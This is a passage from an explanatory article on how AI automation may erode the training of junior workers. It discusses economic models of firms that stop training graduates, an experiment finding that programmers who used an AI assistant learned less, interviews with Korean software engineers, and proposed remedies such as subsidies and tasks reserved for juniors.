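With AI, the firm loses $20,000 on each graduate it trains, so it stops training them, although the industry would gain $70,000 from each one. If every firm keeps training, each hires about as many graduates from rivals as it loses to them, and they all gain. But a firm that stops saves $80,000 per graduate and gives up only $60,000, because it can still hire people its rivals have trained. If every firm stops, they soon run out of trained people to hire.

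Graduates could solve the problem by accepting $20,000 less during training, which would probably be a good investment for them. But many can't afford it, and banks don't usually accept future expertise as collateral.

Afrouzi and colleagues argue that lower pay for individual trainees would not be enough, because how much people learn depends on how many tasks the whole industry leaves to workers. In their model, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, managers use AI to create new tasks, and juniors learn from those tasks and become better managers, who create more of them. Cheaper AI speeds this up. In the other, AI mainly takes over existing tasks and learning slows. Cheaper AI then pushes learning towards zero. The model shows that both outcomes are possible, but not which is more likely.

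### Learning from weaker experts

Training can get worse even if every graduate finds a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) proposes a model in which novices acquire a mentor's tacit knowledge by working alongside them, and later become as skilled as that mentor. Novices therefore accept lower pay to work for the best experts. But their pay can't fall below zero, so the best experts have more applicants than places.

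Suppose ten novices enter a profession each year, and each becomes as skilled as the expert they work for. Six work for experts with a skill of 10 and four for experts with a skill of 6, so the next generation has an average skill of 8.4. AI then halves the number of novices each expert needs. Three novices work for the best experts and two for the next group. The other five go to experts with a skill of 4, who previously couldn't hire anyone at a profit. All ten have jobs, and total output is higher because machines do more of the routine work and more experts are in business. But the next generation's average skill falls to 6.2.

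AI could also increase the number of novices who learn from the best experts. This would happen if it saved those experts so much supervision that each could run more than twice as many projects, because they would then need more than six novices between them. Ide thinks the early evidence on junior employment fits the pessimistic case better, though nobody has yet tracked which mentors displaced graduates end up with. Anecdotally, some graduates are going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, and payroll totals would not show whether they learn less there.

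In the model, a novice learns only from their mentor and never surpasses them. In practice people also learn from books, colleagues and AI, so the real decline would probably be smaller than in the example.

### What programmers learn when AI helps them

The theories above assume that people learn by doing the work themselves. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology* as a reply to Autor, argues that expertise comes from "productive struggle" with errors and uncertainty, and that AI can remove that struggle.

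Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a programme funded by Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. A random half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

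The programmers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic. (The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) Those with AI were not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people need to check AI's work. Programmers without AI also got more practice at this, because they typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI.

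Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How people used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
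| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People in the last three groups scored about as well as those without AI, or better. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use AI. Someone who asks how code works may be more curious, and might have learned more without AI too. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to different ways of using AI to find out whether the method itself helps.

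The experiment was also very different from a junior job. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, the tasks took under an hour, and nobody needed Trio for their work. Participants were told to finish as fast as possible, which discourages learning, though many employers also push for speed. Shen and Tamkin expect newer coding agents to do more harm, because people can use them with even less thought.

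Other research suggests that help from AI doesn't always build skill. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which AI let non-technical consultants do data science, but they could no longer do it without the tool. The customer-support agents described earlier, by contrast, still worked faster during AI outages than they had before using AI. This may be because the agents had used the assistant for months and could read every suggestion before sending it, while a consultant can run code without understanding it.

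### Interviews with engineers in South Korea

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior software engineers and eight students or recent graduates in March 2026. Most of the seniors said they now used AI for work they would once have given to juniors. One, a start-up founder, had let many junior engineers go in late 2025 and saw no effect on productivity. He couldn't think of anything a junior did better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won.

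The same founder learned his trade by doing this work. As a student, he worked part-time at a large company, where he wrote code to order, fixed errors and tested whatever came back. He said that who would become the next seniors was a serious question and that nobody had an answer. But his firm still saves money by not training anyone, as in the poaching example, so knowing about the problem gives him no reason to act differently.

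The students described losing practice before they started work. One student took two similar courses, only one of which had assignments that students could complete with AI. He got the same grade in both but felt he had learned much more in the one without such assignments. He had tried to do assignments without AI, but gave up when everyone else was getting nearly perfect scores. If this is common, grades have become a worse guide to what graduates can do, which gives employers another reason to prefer experienced applicants.

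One senior at a large company said that juniors there did much the same work as before, with AI added. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may have protected those juniors, but this is only a hypothesis based on one person's account. The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because Yu and Moon recruited participants through their own contacts and none of the "juniors" had started a career.

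### How AI could make training better

Some junior work may never have taught much. A trainee who has reviewed 50 contracts probably learns little from the next 500, and a firm that gives those to AI could have the trainee sit in on negotiations instead. *The Capability Transfer* makes a similar assumption in its simulated firm, where people become senior by practising tasks on which they can't trust AI, and routine practice only builds skills that AI already supplies. Under that assumption, losing routine work does no harm in itself, but juniors may not become senior if they also give AI the harder tasks or if few such tasks remain.

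AI can also coach people while they work. The Slow Panic's *The apprenticeship cliff* describes a randomised experiment with Tutor CoPilot, which suggested next steps to human tutors, such as asking a guiding question. Students whose tutors had the tool were more likely to master the topic, and the gains were largest among students of low-rated tutors. The tutors still had to talk to the student and decide what to say, so they kept practising the main part of the job. But the experiment measured how well they taught with the tool, not whether they became better at teaching without it.

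Juniors who start on harder work need to arrive with more skill. Rost and Stephany call this "seniorisation" and cite research by Westby and colleagues on software vacancies. After ChatGPT's release, junior vacancies fell relative to senior ones, and employers asked for more experience, problem-solving and communication in the junior roles that remained. This may be good for the juniors who get hired, but it doesn't help graduates who need a first job to gain that experience.

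Some employers that use AI have hired more juniors. Entry-level staff grew by 12 per cent at the firms in Ramp's records that spent most on AI, although these were small firms that were already growing. But headcounts don't show whether the new recruits are learning to do senior work or mostly passing requests to an AI system.

### Remedies and what each would repair

The proposed remedies address different parts of the problem, so a remedy that makes training affordable may do nothing to make it effective.

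| Remedy | What it would repair | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lower pay for a period after training | Trainees' inability to pay in advance | Trainees bear the cost and may leave anyway |
| Wage subsidies or grants | The firm's loss on each trainee | Taxpayers also pay for training that firms would have done anyway |
| Training shared by an industry | The incentive to hire rivals' trainees | Firms can stay out and still hire the graduates |
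| Better preparation at university | The gap between a beginner's skill and AI's | AI keeps improving while students study |
| Simulated practice | Lost chances to make mistakes and correct them | It produces nothing that clients will buy |
| Real tasks reserved for juniors | Lost practice at work AI can't do | Some work is slower or worse in the meantime |
| A tax on automation profits with a subsidy for creating new tasks | Firms' neglect of how much the industry's workers learn | Firms use the same AI for both purposes |

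In the poaching example, a subsidy of just over $20,000 per graduate, or about a sixth of the salary, would restart training. Garicano notes that Singapore already refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs when firms provide certified training. Firms could instead recover the same amount by paying workers less after training, but only if workers can't escape the agreement by changing jobs. A contract strict enough to prevent that could also trap people with bad employers.

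These payments would not solve the problem in Ide's model if they went equally to every firm, because a graduate would have a job but might still learn from a weaker expert. A subsidy for the best mentors would fit the model better, though it would send public money to some of the most profitable firms.

Simulated practice has precedents in other automated work. Yu and Moon note that American aviation regulators urge airlines to let pilots fly manually, and that nuclear operators must train regularly on simulators. But these pilots and operators already have jobs, and safety rules give their employers a reason to pay for the practice. A law firm could have trainees argue invented cases, but it would have to pay them for that time. In the poaching example, spending $10,000 on simulated practice would raise the firm's loss from $20,000 to $30,000 unless the practice also shortened the training.

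Reserving real tasks for juniors at least produces something useful. One engineer Yu and Moon interviewed said her team has newcomers fix something as small as a missing full stop and take the change through the whole release process. The tasks then get larger, until newcomers have to find a problem themselves. *The Capability Transfer* goes further and has juniors do some of the work AI can't do, without AI's help. In its model, this is the only way to produce new seniors once AI handles all the routine work.

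Other proposals would have juniors practise on AI's output. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches a call-centre career that starts with handling calls, moves on to difficult cases and quality checks, and then to designing AI conversations and supervising operations. It leaves open whether firms would pay for this path or just hire fewer juniors. The plan also depends on beginners recognising AI's mistakes. The ability to find errors suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, so juniors would probably need some practice without AI before they could learn much from checking its work.
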